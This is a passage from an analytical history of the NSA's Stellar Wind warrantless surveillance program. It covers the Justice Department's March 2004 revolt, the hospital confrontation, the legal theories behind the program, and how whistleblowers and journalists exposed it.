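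She also relied heavily on Baker. NBC News' *Judges were warned about NSA spy data* reports that both presiding judges trusted him, and that his superiors, though suspicious of him, kept him in the job for that reason. His honesty made the arrangement possible, but he was also her main source on how well the screening worked, and his mistake about tracing leads went uncorrected for almost two years.

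In 2013, Kollar-Kotelly publicly objected to how a leaked draft report by the NSA inspector general portrayed the court's role (Leonnig, Nakashima and Gellman 2013, *Secret-court judges upset at portrayal of ‘collaboration’ with government*). Her record supports her objection to the word "collaboration", since she imposed stricter rules than Lamberth and kept pushing for her colleagues to be told about the program. But the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the court had effectively become part of the program's operations once it had to manage the program's effects on FISA applications. He also called it "unduly restrictive and short-sighted" to brief only one judge.

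Briefing all eleven judges would have let them discuss the legal problems and share the work, but they would still have had no case to decide until July 2004, when the government first asked the court to approve part of the program.

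## The Justice Department's revolt of March 2004

The government asked for the FISA Court's approval only after Justice Department lawyers had turned against part of Stellar Wind. The change began when John Yoo was passed over for head of the Office of Legal Counsel. The White House wanted him to succeed Jay Bybee, who left in March 2003. Ashcroft blocked the move and Yoo resigned in May, Jack Goldsmith told the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. As head of the office, Yoo would have been responsible for finding the mistakes in his own opinions.

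### The review of 2003

Addington asked Patrick Philbin, Yoo's replacement, only to check the threat memoranda and advise Ashcroft on whether to keep certifying the program. He also told Philbin not to discuss the program with James Baker, an instruction Philbin ignored. Philbin expected the job to take little time. But he had practiced telecommunications law, and he visited the NSA three times that summer to learn how the collection worked. Goldsmith later said that 99 out of 100 lawyers in Philbin's position would have relied on the existing opinions.

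Philbin found that Yoo's descriptions did not match what the NSA was doing, and decided he had to "build from the ground up". He assumed Congress would examine the program one day and wanted a legal analysis that would protect the president when it did.

Goldsmith joined Philbin in November. On the way to the briefing, Philbin told him to "prepare for your mind to be blown." The briefing took about five minutes, and at first Goldsmith thought the program didn't seem so bad. He changed his mind after studying it for three weeks. In December he warned Gonzales and Addington that the program might not survive in its current form. By his account, the White House promised several times to stop it if the department could not support it legally.

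Gonzales did not recall any specific discussion of these concerns until March 2004. Goldsmith's notes from the time support his account, and the inspector general accepted it. Still, Goldsmith had not yet concluded that the program was illegal, and Ashcroft recertified it in December and January on Goldsmith's advice.

### What the lawyers could not support

The government has blacked out most of the passages that describe the disputed activities, but other documents supply much of what is missing. Sanchez concluded from the documents Snowden leaked that the dispute was about the wholesale collection of internet metadata. The leaked NSA report supports this, since according to EFF it records that Bush withdrew the authority for this collection on March 19, 2004.

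One problem was that the NSA was collecting more than Bush's orders appeared to allow. On their face, the orders covered metadata only if the communication had at least one end abroad, involved no known US citizen or had a link to terrorism. But the NSA was copying records in bulk, which inevitably included records of messages between Americans inside the US with no link to terrorism. ABA Journal's *Justice officials threatened mass resignation over retroactive approval of NSA program* describes the disputed material as purely domestic metadata from phone calls and emails.

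A better-worded order could close that gap, but it could not settle whether the collection violated FISA. The internet records were probably harder to defend under FISA than the phone records. The phone records were copies of billing files, but the NSA took the internet metadata from messages in transit, which looks much more like the interception that FISA regulated. The government has not released enough of the department's reasoning to confirm that this difference was decisive.

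The lawyers also narrowed the list of permitted targets. Their new legal theory depended on Congress's authorization to use force against those responsible for September 11, so it could cover al-Qaeda and its affiliates but not the Iraqi Intelligence Service, which the NSA had been targeting for a year.

James Comey, the new deputy attorney general, gained access to Stellar Wind on February 17, 2004. He later explained that Goldsmith and Philbin were applying a more lenient test than usual. Before the government starts something new, the Office of Legal Counsel normally asks what the best reading of the law is. Because Stellar Wind was already running, they asked only whether reasonable legal arguments could support it. Most of the program passed, but they objected to the rest even under this easier test.

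### March 4 to March 9

The order in force was due to expire on March 11. Several participants kept notes on the week before that date. FBI director Robert Mueller started a log because he expected to face questions about these events one day.

On March 4, Comey explained the problem to Ashcroft over lunch, using salt and pepper shakers and a knife to represent content, telephone metadata and internet metadata. Ashcroft, who had certified the program about 20 times and blamed himself, told Comey to "just fix it". Three hours later Ashcroft went into the hospital with severe gallstone pancreatitis. The next day Comey took over the powers of the attorney general, and the department notified the White House by fax.

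On March 5, Gonzales asked Goldsmith for a letter stating that Yoo's opinions "covered the program". According to Philbin, Gonzales was not asking for a new judgment on whether the program was lawful. But to answer, Goldsmith and Philbin had to compare the opinions in detail with the actual collection, and they concluded that parts of the collection had never received a proper legal review. Goldsmith said this was when the "presumption in favor of legality flipped".

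They told Gonzales and Addington on Saturday, March 6. According to the Inspectors General of the DOJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI, the two men "reacted calmly" but said the next day that they disagreed and saw no need to change the program. Goldsmith's entry for Monday reads only "Silence."

On Tuesday, March 9, there were three meetings at the White House:

- **Early morning.** Gonzales kept Philbin out of the room and asked Goldsmith for a "30-day bridge". He argued that Ashcroft was in no condition to sign the renewal but would be well enough in a month. Goldsmith refused.
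- **Noon.** Cheney, Hayden, Mueller and others met without Comey and his lawyers. Cheney suggested that Bush might have to renew the program without the department. "I could have a problem with that," Mueller replied.
- **Four o'clock.** About ten NSA analysts presented the program's successes to Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin. Comey found the examples weak but did not argue, because his objection was to the program's legality.

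At the last meeting, Cheney warned Comey that he would be risking thousands of lives. Comey offered to support the rest of the program if the White House gave up the disputed part, but it refused. At a meeting that month, Addington told Goldsmith that if he narrowed the program, he would have the blood of 100,000 Americans on his hands.

### March 10: Congress and the hospital

The next day Bush had Cheney call the Gang of Eight to the White House. Nobody from the Justice Department attended, so the leaders heard about its objections only from officials who disagreed with them. Gonzales later said the meeting was meant to explain why new legislation was needed, not to debate the legal dispute.

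According to Gonzales's notes, Senator Pat Roberts said that Comey "should be fired" if he would not certify the program. Representative Jane Harman suggested giving another branch of government, perhaps the FISA Court, a role in it. Senator Tom Daschle thought that Congress could not pass a law without the program becoming public. Cheney concluded that the program should continue for 30 to 45 days while they looked for a legislative solution.

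These notes are weak evidence of what the leaders agreed to. Gonzales wrote them a few days later, probably over the following weekend. He left a gap in his account of Nancy Pelosi's remarks and filled it a day or so afterward. The words he added, that everyone was comfortable and the program should go forward, are the clearest endorsement in the document. Pelosi's office later said she had made her disagreement clear.

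That evening, Bush sent Gonzales and Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, to the hospital. Ashcroft was in intensive care the day after surgery, and his wife had asked that nobody call him. She took the call from Bush and Card and learned that the visitors were on their way. Ashcroft's chief of staff warned Comey, who was on his way home and had his driver turn on the emergency lights and head for the hospital. Comey called Mueller, who told the FBI agents guarding Ashcroft not to let anyone remove Comey from the room. The agents asked whether Secret Service officers were coming with the White House party, apparently because they feared a standoff.

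Gonzales and Card entered at 7:35, according to an agent's log. Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin were already there. Gonzales carried the new order in an envelope and said it was time to renew the program. Comey told the Senate in May 2007 that Ashcroft lifted his head from the pillow and explained the department's objections in strong terms, then said his own view didn't matter because Comey was the attorney general.

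According to Goldsmith's notes, Ashcroft also complained about who had access to the program. He said people in other agencies knew about it, while the White House had shut out his own chief of staff and, until recently, his deputy. The visitors left after five minutes. Mueller arrived just afterward and found Ashcroft "feeble, barely articulate, clearly stressed."

Comey testified that he thought he had seen "an effort to take advantage of a very sick man". Gonzales gave the Senate a different account in July 2007. He said that Ashcroft needed to know the congressional leaders' views and could reclaim his powers if he felt well enough, and that nobody would have sought his approval unless he was fully competent. He also disputed Goldsmith's note that Ashcroft had said he was "not prepared to sign anything."

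Gonzales's explanation is hard to accept. According to Goldsmith, Gonzales had argued a day earlier that Ashcroft was too sick to sign, yet he brought the order to the hospital. The White House also claimed at first that the department had not told it about Comey's new role. Goldsmith's office retrieved the fax confirmation from a wastebasket, and a White House lawyer then acknowledged that the notice had arrived.

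### The order of March 11 and the word "acquired"

Bush renewed the program the next morning. Gonzales certified the order in place of the attorney general.

Hayden agreed that the NSA would continue the program without the department's approval. His reasons were that the congressional leaders supported it, the department had approved it for two and a half years, and his own lawyers said it was legal. None of these reasons answered the new objection. The leaders had not heard from the department, the earlier approvals had relied on Yoo's opinions, and the NSA's lawyers had never been able to read those opinions in full.

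In the March 11 order, Bush responded to the dispute by explicitly asserting, as he had not in earlier orders, that his authority as commander in chief overrode FISA and the criminal wiretap law. This was Yoo's original argument. Steven Bradbury, who later led the Office of Legal Counsel, thought the wording was meant to show that Bush rejected Goldsmith and Philbin's analysis and to protect the people who had carried out the program.

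Addington also drafted what officials called a "fix" for the gap between the orders and the NSA's practice. *George W. Bush Made Retroactive N.S.A. ‘Fix’ After Hospital Room Showdown*, a 2015 New York Times report copied by Infowarrior, describes the new wording. It let the NSA "obtain and retain" metadata in general, but treated the agency as having "acquired" only the records that analysts specifically searched for.

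Suppose two Americans in Ohio exchange emails that have nothing to do with terrorism. If copying the record of their contact counts as acquiring it, the old limits kept the NSA from taking it. If the NSA acquires the record only when an analyst retrieves it, the agency could copy it, along with everyone else's, and keep it indefinitely. The limits appeared to restrict whose records the government could have, but under this second reading they would apply only to searches.

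Bush also claimed that the earlier orders had always meant this, which would mean the NSA had never exceeded them. Techdirt's *George W. Bush Tried To Retroactively Declare Illegal, Unconstitutional NSA Surveillance Legal* (2015) attacked the claim as a way around the Constitution. Comey told senators in a closed session that the additions were an attempt to "fix the record".

The distinction has some merit, because most of the records would never reach a human reader, and a search reveals far more about a person than storage does. It also had some precedent in a 1982 Defense Department regulation, which treated electronic data as "collected" only once someone had processed it into intelligible form. But storing the records makes it possible to search them later, under whatever rules then apply, and the people affected have no way to know when those rules change.

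More fundamentally, Bush's new definition of "acquisition" could not change what Congress had meant by the word in FISA's definition of electronic surveillance. It could only define the word in his own order, and Philbin thought the language was "sufficient" for that, if clumsy. The department could therefore accept that the order now described the collection and still object that the collection was illegal.

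### The planned resignations

On March 11, Gonzales called Goldsmith three times. He first told Goldsmith that the department should not contradict the president's view of the law, then told him to continue his analysis, and then told him to suspend it. Goldsmith and Philbin went to Gonzales's house at about 11 that night with a letter recording the confusion. In it, Goldsmith repeated that nobody should rely on the old opinions to support the whole program.

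Comey had already drafted a resignation letter in which he called the events an "apocalyptic situation". He believed at least eight others were ready to leave, including Mueller, Goldsmith and Philbin. Ashcroft's chief of staff asked people to wait until Ashcroft could resign with them.

Their reasons varied. Daniel Levin, who had briefed Baker on the program in 2001, was not sure the disputed collection was illegal but thought the hospital visit was outrageous. The FBI's general counsel said the bureau's main concern was the rule of law, not privacy. Baker decided to stay, partly to protect the government's relationship with the FISA Court. Goldsmith was still undecided several days later, amid fears that mass resignations would start a panic and expose the program.

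At about 1:30 a.m. on March 12, Mueller wrote a letter withdrawing the FBI from the program until the attorney general clarified whether it was legal. He wrote that he would resign if the president ordered the bureau to continue without that clarification.

A few hours later, after the daily threat briefing, Bush asked Comey into his private study. As Comey recalled it, Bush complained that the department had "whipped this on me" at the last minute. Comey replied that the president's staff had known for weeks and was misleading him. Bush asked for time until May 6, when the order expired, and said he would shut the program down if Congress had not changed FISA by then. Comey still would not certify it. As he left, he told Bush that Mueller was about to resign.

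Bush met with Mueller next. According to Mueller's log, Bush said he would be "justly held accountable" if he failed to do everything possible to prevent another attack. Mueller answered that he had his own duty to make sure the FBI acted legally, and that a presidential order alone could not ensure that. Bush then told him to work with Comey and the intelligence agencies to fix the legal problems, which was enough to prevent the resignations.

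The revolt did not stop the collection. On the same day, Comey decided that the department and the FBI would keep cooperating with the NSA. Goldsmith justified this in a one-page memorandum, reasoning that the president had determined the program was lawful and that his determination bound the whole executive branch, including the attorney general.

### From March 14 to the retreat

The department's lawyers finally got help on March 12, when at least three more of their colleagues gained access to the program. Two days later, lawyers from the department, the FBI, the CIA and the NSA went through the analysis together. Goldsmith said the meeting was meant to reach consensus and did.

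On March 16, Comey sent Gonzales his conclusions in writing because he wanted a permanent record that historians would find. Solicitor General Theodore Olson, who argued the government's cases before the Supreme Court, called the document a "poke in the eye" to the White House. Gonzales replied that evening that the president had settled the question for the executive branch and wanted only the department's thoughts on alternatives. But he also telephoned Comey and told him not to get too heated about the reply, which Comey suspected Addington had written.

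On the afternoon of March 16, Gonzales asked Mueller whether he would resign if Bush continued the disputed activity. Mueller said he would seriously consider it. The next day, Gonzales told Comey that Bush had decided to change the program.

Bush signed the change on March 19 and gave the NSA a week to stop collecting internet metadata in bulk and to block access to what it had already stored. The NSA therefore continued the collection for fifteen days after Bush renewed it over the Justice Department's objection.

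### Why Bush gave way

Gonzales told the inspector general that the threatened resignations were not the reason for Bush's decision, but he cited executive privilege and would not explain further. Bush's and Cheney's memoirs contradict him. In *Decision Points* (2010), Bush wrote that he had felt blindsided and did not want to repeat the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the leaders of the Justice Department left rather than carry out President Nixon's order to fire the Watergate prosecutor. Cheney wrote in *In My Time* (2011) that Bush made the change in response to the resignation threats, though he remained confident of his authority.

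The inspector general also thought the threats had been a significant factor, but could not be certain without interviewing the main White House witnesses. The Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI list Card and Addington among those who declined or did not answer interview requests.

The accounts differ on who was to blame for the late warning. Bush was right that the news reached him late. By Gonzales's account, Bush learned of the impasse after the March 9 meeting, two days before the deadline. But Goldsmith had been raising his concerns with Gonzales and Addington since December. Gonzales said he would not have taken such concerns to the president while Ashcroft was still certifying the program, because the president could do nothing about them. Ashcroft was certifying it while he waited for the lawyers to finish, so his signatures helped keep Bush unaware of the problem.

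### Gonzales's testimony to Congress

In February 2006, Gonzales, who had become attorney general the year before, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that there had been no serious disagreement about the program the president had confirmed. After Comey's testimony in 2007 appeared to contradict this, Gonzales said the disagreement had been about "other intelligence activities". Two days later, Mueller told a House committee that it had concerned a widely discussed NSA program.

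Gonzales's defense depended on what "the program" covered. In December 2005, Bush had acknowledged only the interception of international calls and emails, which the administration called the Terrorist Surveillance Program. The main dispute in 2004 was over metadata, so Gonzales's statement could be accurate if "the program" meant only what Bush had described.

But the NSA ran all of these activities under one presidential order, code name and access list. The lawyers had also changed which groups the NSA could target, which affected the interception of calls and emails too. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that Gonzales did not intend to mislead Congress, but that his testimony was inaccurate and misled people who did not know about the program. Senators without access could not tell that the administration was using the name for only part of a larger operation.

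### Goldsmith's new legal theory

On May 6, 2004, Goldsmith completed a 108-page opinion to replace Yoo's. He started from the authorization to use military force that Congress had passed on September 14, 2001, which let the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible for the attacks. Armies have long intercepted enemy communications, so Goldsmith argued that the authorization included surveillance of al-Qaeda, both inside the United States and abroad, and created an exception to FISA.

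Goldsmith had two fallback arguments. The first was that if the authorization left the matter unclear, the government should read FISA in a way that avoided a constitutional conflict. The second, a last resort, was Yoo's boldest claim, that if FISA did forbid the surveillance, it was unconstitutional when applied to a president trying to prevent another attack by a wartime enemy.

He found the surveillance reasonable under the Fourth Amendment after weighing the government's interest in preventing attacks against the intrusion of listening to selected communications. He noted that the balance could change if the threat receded. He thought metadata needed no such balancing because the Supreme Court had ruled in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) that people have no legitimate expectation of privacy in the numbers they dial.

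Goldsmith's opinion was a clear improvement on Yoo's. It described the collection more accurately and dealt with the laws Yoo had left out. Its main argument was also limited to the enemy that Congress had named.

The public first saw a version of the theory after the program was exposed. Gonzales and Hayden briefed reporters on the legal issues on December 19, 2005, according to the White House transcript in court exhibits hosted by EFF (2007). In January 2006, the Justice Department published a 42-page white paper defending the part of the program that Bush had acknowledged. Fourteen constitutional scholars and former officials, including the former FBI director William Sessions, rejected the theory in letters to Congress that winter.

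The department's best support was *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), which the Supreme Court decided several weeks after Goldsmith finished his memo. A federal law barred the detention of American citizens except under an act of Congress. Five justices accepted that the authorization to use force was such an act, though it did not mention detention. The department argued that if such general language let the government detain an American captured in Afghanistan, it also let the government listen to his calls.

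Surveillance was different because Congress had regulated it in much more detail. The theory had to get past three obstacles.

The department pointed out that FISA punished officials only for surveillance not "authorized by statute", and the authorization to use force was a statute. The scholars replied that this phrase referred to the laws listed in the exclusivity clause, FISA and the criminal wiretap law. Their reading is stronger, because the clause would exclude very little if any later law with broad enough wording could authorize surveillance, and because courts are reluctant to find that a general law has implicitly overridden a specific one.

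In 1978 the House wanted to let the president conduct surveillance without the court's approval for a year after a declaration of war, but House and Senate negotiators settled on fifteen days, to give Congress time to consider amending FISA. Goldsmith argued that the 2001 authorization to use force was the kind of wartime legislation the negotiators had expected. But they had written of an "amendment to this act", and the authorization did not mention FISA or surveillance. Congress then amended FISA twice in the last three months of 2001 without suggesting that it no longer applied to al-Qaeda. It would also be odd if a formal declaration of war gave the president only fifteen days while a lesser authorization gave him unlimited time.

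In June 2006, in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, the Supreme Court struck down the military commissions that Bush had set up to try suspected terrorists. The administration had relied partly on the same authorization to use force. The Court found no sign in it that Congress had meant to change the existing law on military trials, and added that a president may not disregard limits that Congress has properly placed on his war powers.

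The Justice Department argued that *Hamdan* did not affect surveillance because FISA, unlike the law on military trials, allowed other statutes to authorize exceptions. This argument again relied on the weak reading of the exclusivity clause. *Hamdan* did not decide whether Congress can restrict wartime surveillance, and the Supreme Court never ruled on Stellar Wind. But *Hamdan* made the program's main legal theory much harder to defend and left the program more dependent on Goldsmith's last resort.

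The White House's behavior also counts against the theory. In March 2004, it told congressional leaders that the program needed new legislation. That fits the theory if the program lacked legal authority only for internet metadata, but Gonzales gave a broader explanation in December 2005. He told reporters that members of Congress had advised that amending FISA to deal with this kind of threat would be "difficult, if not impossible". It is hard to argue that Congress had already approved something that officials doubted it would approve.

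### How well the revolt worked as a check

| Part of the program | After March 2004 |
|---|---|
| Internet metadata | Bulk collection stopped by March 26, then resumed in July under a court order |
| Telephone metadata | Bulk collection continued under presidential authorization |
| Calls and emails | Interception continued, limited to al-Qaeda and its affiliates |
| Certification | Gonzales certified the March order and two changes to it; Ashcroft resumed in May |

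The revolt forced a determined president to give up surveillance he believed was saving lives, and it improved supervision of the surveillance that remained. In late March, Goldsmith and Philbin checked whether the NSA was following the new rules on searching metadata. Goldsmith explained to the agency's staff that analysts needed a reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts, that a target belonged to a terrorist group covered by the order. He acknowledged that the department lacked the resources for a professional audit.

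But the lawyers wanted a program they could defend, not an end to warrantless surveillance, and the halt to internet collection lasted less than four months. Mother Jones (2008), reviewing press reports of the shutdown, questioned whether the rebellion had worked. emptywheel's *The Hospital Confrontation Heroes of Rule of Law Gutted Separation of Powers* criticized the same officials for arguing to the FISA Court soon afterward that it had to approve the collection. The criticism has force, although moving the program under the court gave a judge the power to set conditions on it for the first time.

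The revolt was also slow and depended heavily on individuals. It came ten months after Philbin gained access and almost two and a half years after the program began. It might not have happened if Yoo had won his promotion, if Philbin had trusted the existing opinions or if Ashcroft had signed the paper in the hospital. The officials' legal advice did not move Bush on March 11. He changed course only after they made clear that they might resign. Their resignations would have embarrassed the White House and could have exposed the program.

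Few people outside the executive branch knew of the dispute at the time. The congressional leaders heard the White House's side, and Judge Kollar-Kotelly learned that the March order lacked the department's certification. Mueller suggested briefing the Judiciary Committees, and Comey warned Gonzales that overriding an act of Congress raised "serious issues" about what Congress had to know. Gonzales replied that the president controlled access to the nation's secrets.

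## How the program was exposed

Most of the people who exposed Stellar Wind had no official access to it. Several noticed its effects on their own work, and some tried to raise the problem inside the government before anyone went to the press.

### The complaints inside the government

Before September 11, NSA employees including Bill Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis developed ThinThread, a prototype system for collecting and analyzing digital communications. Hayden preferred Trailblazer, a far more expensive system that relied on outside contractors. Unlike Trailblazer, ThinThread automatically encrypted information about Americans, according to emptywheel's *Thomas Drake*. Hayden said ThinThread could not handle the volume and variety of modern communications, The Intercept reported.

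Binney, Wiebe and Loomis left the NSA around the end of October 2001. The American Conservative says they left because they discovered that the agency was using parts of ThinThread, without the privacy protections, to monitor Americans without warrants. Electrospaces says Binney left because the agency had chosen Trailblazer. The group had both grievances but formally complained about only one.

In September 2002 the three men and Diane Roark, who had worked for the Republicans on the House intelligence committee, complained about Trailblazer to the Pentagon's inspector general. They alleged that the NSA had wasted money, ignored solutions to urgent security needs, and altered or suppressed studies. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA executive who had stayed at the agency, helped the auditors.

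The complaint led to an audit, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004). Much of the report remains redacted, but the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight concluded that it supported the allegations of waste (*Inspector General's Report Backs NSA Whistleblower's Allegations of Waste*). Many interviewees asked to remain anonymous because they feared reprisals from NSA managers. The NSA rejected two of the audit's recommendations and accepted the others only in part. It abandoned Trailblazer in 2006.

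The objections to domestic collection went through informal channels and achieved less. Roark has said she raised them within the House committee and then with Hayden, who assured her the NSA was acting lawfully. Drake has said an NSA lawyer told him the White House had approved the program. Neither conversation led to an investigation.

An auditor with an ordinary clearance could examine a wasteful computer project, but investigating Stellar Wind required access that the White House controlled. Roark's committee chair, Porter Goss, knew about the program but could not discuss it with his staff. The group also talked about going to the press, which Wiebe called "the nuclear option", but kept to official channels at that stage.

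### Thomas Tamm's phone call

Thomas Tamm joined James Baker's office at the Justice Department in 2003 and noticed that some FISA applications were handled specially, though they looked no different to him from the rest. He told his story in Newsweek (Isikoff, *The Fed Who Blew the Whistle*, 2008). By his account, when he asked a senior colleague about "the program", she warned him off the subject and said she assumed it was illegal.

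Nobody could explain the screening to the staff who handled the applications, and the secrecy made at least one of them suspicious.

In the spring of 2004 Tamm met a former colleague who worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee. He asked her to find out whether anyone on the intelligence committee knew what was going on. When they met again some weeks later, she said she could not tell him what she had learned and urged him to drop it. He then used a pay phone in a subway station to call Eric Lichtblau, who covered the Justice Department for *The New York Times*.

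Tamm had never been given access to the program, so he could tell Lichtblau only that some kind of domestic surveillance existed and that the Justice Department was hiding it from most of the FISA Court. He had other reasons to be angry with the administration, including its use of the death penalty and its interrogation policies, and he gave $300 to the Democratic Party that September. His tip was important because it sent Lichtblau looking for people who knew more. The *Times* eventually relied on nearly a dozen current and former officials.

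### The year the Times held the story

James Risen, who covered intelligence for the *Times*, had heard about the program separately, and the two reporters had a draft by the fall of 2004. *The Biggest Secret*, Risen's 2018 account in The Intercept, describes how he then talked his way into a phone call with Hayden and read him the opening paragraphs. Hayden gasped, then said that whatever the NSA was doing was legal and effective.

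Within days Hayden asked Philip Taubman, the paper's Washington bureau chief, not to publish. The acting CIA director, John McLaughlin, made the same request without admitting that the program existed. He argued that if there were such a program, it would be important to keep it secret.

A week or two before the November election, the executive editor, Bill Keller, decided to hold the story. Risen had warned him that a source might take the story elsewhere, which made Keller wonder whether the source had a political agenda. Keller said he did not want the story's possible effect on the election to influence his decision. Risen answered that holding it would affect the election too.

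The reporters tried again after the election. Hayden invited Taubman to the NSA to meet people who worked on the program, on condition that he keep the technical details from everyone, including Risen and Lichtblau. Much like Senator Rockefeller a year earlier, Taubman had heard the government's case in secret and could not test it with the colleagues best able to find its weaknesses.

Other officials left out important facts. James Comey told the reporters that he had some qualms about the program but thought it was too important to disclose. He did not mention that he and other senior officials had nearly resigned over it that March. Representative Jane Harman called Taubman to say that the congressional leaders who knew about the program strongly supported it. In mid-December 2004, Taubman decided not to publish the story.

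Risen then put the story in his book *State of War*, due out in January 2006, and told the *Times* in the late summer or early fall of 2005. The editors reopened discussions with the administration. Officials assured them that the NSA was collecting only metadata and did not listen to calls or read emails without a court's approval. This was false, and Keller said he began to change his mind once the reporters convinced him it was. Lichtblau also found a source who said some officials feared prosecution.

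In early December, Bush told *Times* publisher Arthur Sulzberger in the Oval Office that he would have blood on his hands if he published the story. Days later, Lichtblau learned that the White House had considered asking a court to block publication. The *Times* put the story online at once and printed it on December 16.

The article said that the paper had waited a year "to conduct additional reporting". That reporting did produce evidence that officials had doubted the program's legality, the part of the story Keller had found least convincing in 2004. But the book's deadline also influenced the decision to publish. Jill Abramson, a senior editor, recalled telling Keller that they would "look like idiots" if the book came out while they were still holding the story.

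The delay covered a presidential election and most of a year's debate over renewing the USA PATRIOT Act. At one hearing, Lichtblau heard Harman call for tighter limits on the act. When he asked how that fit with her support for the NSA program, she scolded him in a whisper because her aides did not know about the program. The story appeared on the day the Senate was due to vote on renewal, and lawmakers forced a postponement.

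The public first learned from the article that the NSA was intercepting international calls and emails of people inside the United States without court orders. The *Times* put the number of people at "hundreds, perhaps thousands". That was a good estimate, since the NSA later counted 3,018 American phone numbers and email addresses over the life of the program.

### Room 641A and the phone records

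After reading about the program, Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, took company documents to the digital rights group EFF in January 2006. The documents described equipment in the San Francisco building where he had worked, and EFF used them in a lawsuit against AT&T.

Optical fibers carry data as pulses of light. AT&T had installed a splitter, a device that divides the light between two fibers so that each carries a complete copy of the data. One copy continued to its destination, and the other went to Room 641A, which ordinary AT&T technicians could not enter. Some of the fibers connected AT&T's network to other companies' networks, so the splitter also copied traffic from people who were not AT&T customers.

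Klein's documents gave the public its first detailed view of how a phone company could hand internet traffic to the NSA. Klein knew what traffic entered the room but didn't know how much of it the NSA kept. The equipment could have selected the messages of a few targets and discarded everything else, or stored much more.

In 2018, journalists identified eight AT&T sites, including the building where Klein had worked. Electrospaces similarly argues that the purpose of these sites was to collect the communications of foreign targets. That may be right, but a splitter copies everything on the fiber, so the public still had to trust the government about what happened to the copies.

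In May 2006, *USA Today* reported that the NSA was collecting the calling records of tens of millions of Americans. It named AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth as the suppliers and said that Qwest had refused to take part. This was the first detailed account of Stellar Wind's bulk collection of telephone metadata. The following month, the newspaper said it could not confirm that Verizon and BellSouth had contracted to supply the records, though it stood by its report that the database existed. The main claim was correct, but the government's silence made it easy to doubt the whole story.

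### What the "Terrorist Surveillance Program" left out

Bush responded to the *Times* article the next day. He acknowledged that the NSA, on his orders, was intercepting international calls and emails if they involved someone known to have ties to al-Qaeda or an allied group. In January 2006 the administration began calling this the Terrorist Surveillance Program.

The name "Terrorist Surveillance Program" did not cover the metadata, which the NSA collected under the same presidential orders. If a reporter asked whether the NSA was storing records of calls between two people in Ohio, an official could reply that the Terrorist Surveillance Program involved only international communications of suspected terrorists. This would be true of the program Bush had described, but the reporter could easily take it as a denial.

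In 2005, officials privately admitted the metadata collection to *Times* editors but denied the warrantless interception. After publication, Bush admitted the interception and said nothing about the metadata. Each time, the administration acknowledged the part that seemed easier to defend, or that it could no longer deny.

The director of national intelligence, Mike McConnell, came close to explaining this in July 2007. He wrote to Senator Arlen Specter that Bush had authorized several intelligence activities in a single order and had publicly acknowledged only one. McConnell did not describe the others.

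| What the NSA collected | First substantial public report | Official confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Calls and emails | December 2005, *The New York Times* | December 2005 |
| Telephone metadata | May 2006, *USA Today* | December 2013 |
| Internet metadata | December 2008, Newsweek | December 2013 |

Newsweek's 2008 coverage also revealed the code name Stellar Wind. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a short accompanying article more interesting than the profile of Tamm, because it reported that the hospital confrontation had been about the wholesale collection of records, not the content of calls (Blaze (2008), in *Domestic surveillance and warrantless wiretaps*). The public had known about the confrontation for more than a year and a half without knowing what it was about.

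### Snowden and the draft report

The inspectors general published a short report in July 2009 that referred to the rest of the program only as "Other Intelligence Activities". Edward Snowden, then working at an NSA site in Japan, read the report and looked for the classified version.

Snowden has given inconsistent accounts of when he found the document. His memoir suggests 2009 or 2010, but in a 2019 interview he said 2012, when he was working in Hawaii. He said the document turned up during a search for classified material stored in the wrong place. The journalist Barton Gellman reported that it was among the files of a senior NSA official, which the network had copied to a temporary folder when the official visited Hawaii. If so, an ordinary file-handling mistake bypassed an access list that had been carefully controlled for years.

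In June 2013, The Guardian published the NSA inspector general's draft report of March 2009. It showed for the first time how the collection of content and metadata fit together, how many phone numbers and email addresses the NSA had targeted, and how companies had taken part.

The official version, which the government released in 2015, was less informative than the one Snowden leaked. The government blacked out the whole section on what Hayden did in the days after September 11, which was already public in Snowden's copy (emptywheel's *In Newly Released IG Reports, Administration Redacted Discussion of the Bill Binney* (2015)). It also redacted the subject of the 2004 dispute, which Snowden's documents had already revealed, according to the New York Times report *Declassified Report Shows Doubts About Value of N.S.A.’s Warrantless Spying*.

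### What happened to the sources

The Justice Department announced a criminal investigation into the *Times* leak on December 30, 2005. On August 1, 2007, eighteen FBI agents, some of them armed, searched Tamm's home and questioned his wife and two of his children, who did not know what he had done. Tamm suspected that the agents had found him through an email he sent to his Senate contact from his office computer.

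Tamm refused to plead guilty to a felony. The Justice Department announced in 2011 that it would not prosecute him, but the District of Columbia's bar authorities continued a disciplinary case they had opened in 2009 (The Intercept's *Almost 12 Years After Calling a Reporter, DOJ Whistleblower Slapped With Ethics* (2016)). In March 2016 he agreed to a public censure, which the District of Columbia Court of Appeals approved that August. One mitigating factor was that he intended to make the government comply with the law, according to ABA Journal's *Former Justice Department lawyer is censured for telling journalist about wiretap program*.

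The investigation also extended to the people who had complained about Trailblazer. In July 2007, FBI agents searched the homes of Binney, Wiebe, Loomis and Roark, none of whom was ever charged. They searched Drake's home that November. Drake had been in contact with a Baltimore Sun reporter who wrote about mismanagement at the NSA, but he denied giving her classified information.

In April 2010 a grand jury indicted Drake on ten counts, some of them under the Espionage Act of 1917, a law best known for its use against spies (Mayer 2011, *The Secret Sharer*). According to POGO, most of the Espionage Act charges concerned documents connected with his help for the Pentagon audit. His defenders disputed whether the documents were classified.

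Prosecutors dropped all ten counts in June 2011, days before the trial, and Drake pleaded guilty to the misdemeanor of exceeding his authorized use of a government computer. The judge sentenced him to a year's probation and community service, and criticized the government for leaving him under suspicion for so long.

The government never convicted anyone of leaking the program to the *Times*, and it did not prosecute the newspaper. It subpoenaed Risen in 2008 over a different chapter of his book, about a CIA operation involving Iran, and did not give up trying to make him testify until 2015. Prosecutors charged Snowden under the Espionage Act in June 2013, and Russia granted him asylum.

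Klein was not prosecuted, but he complained to Mayer that Bush's officials had been "let off" and the phone companies had received legal immunity, while the Obama administration prosecuted whistleblowers (quoted by the Federation of American Scientists).

### Whether the leaks were justified

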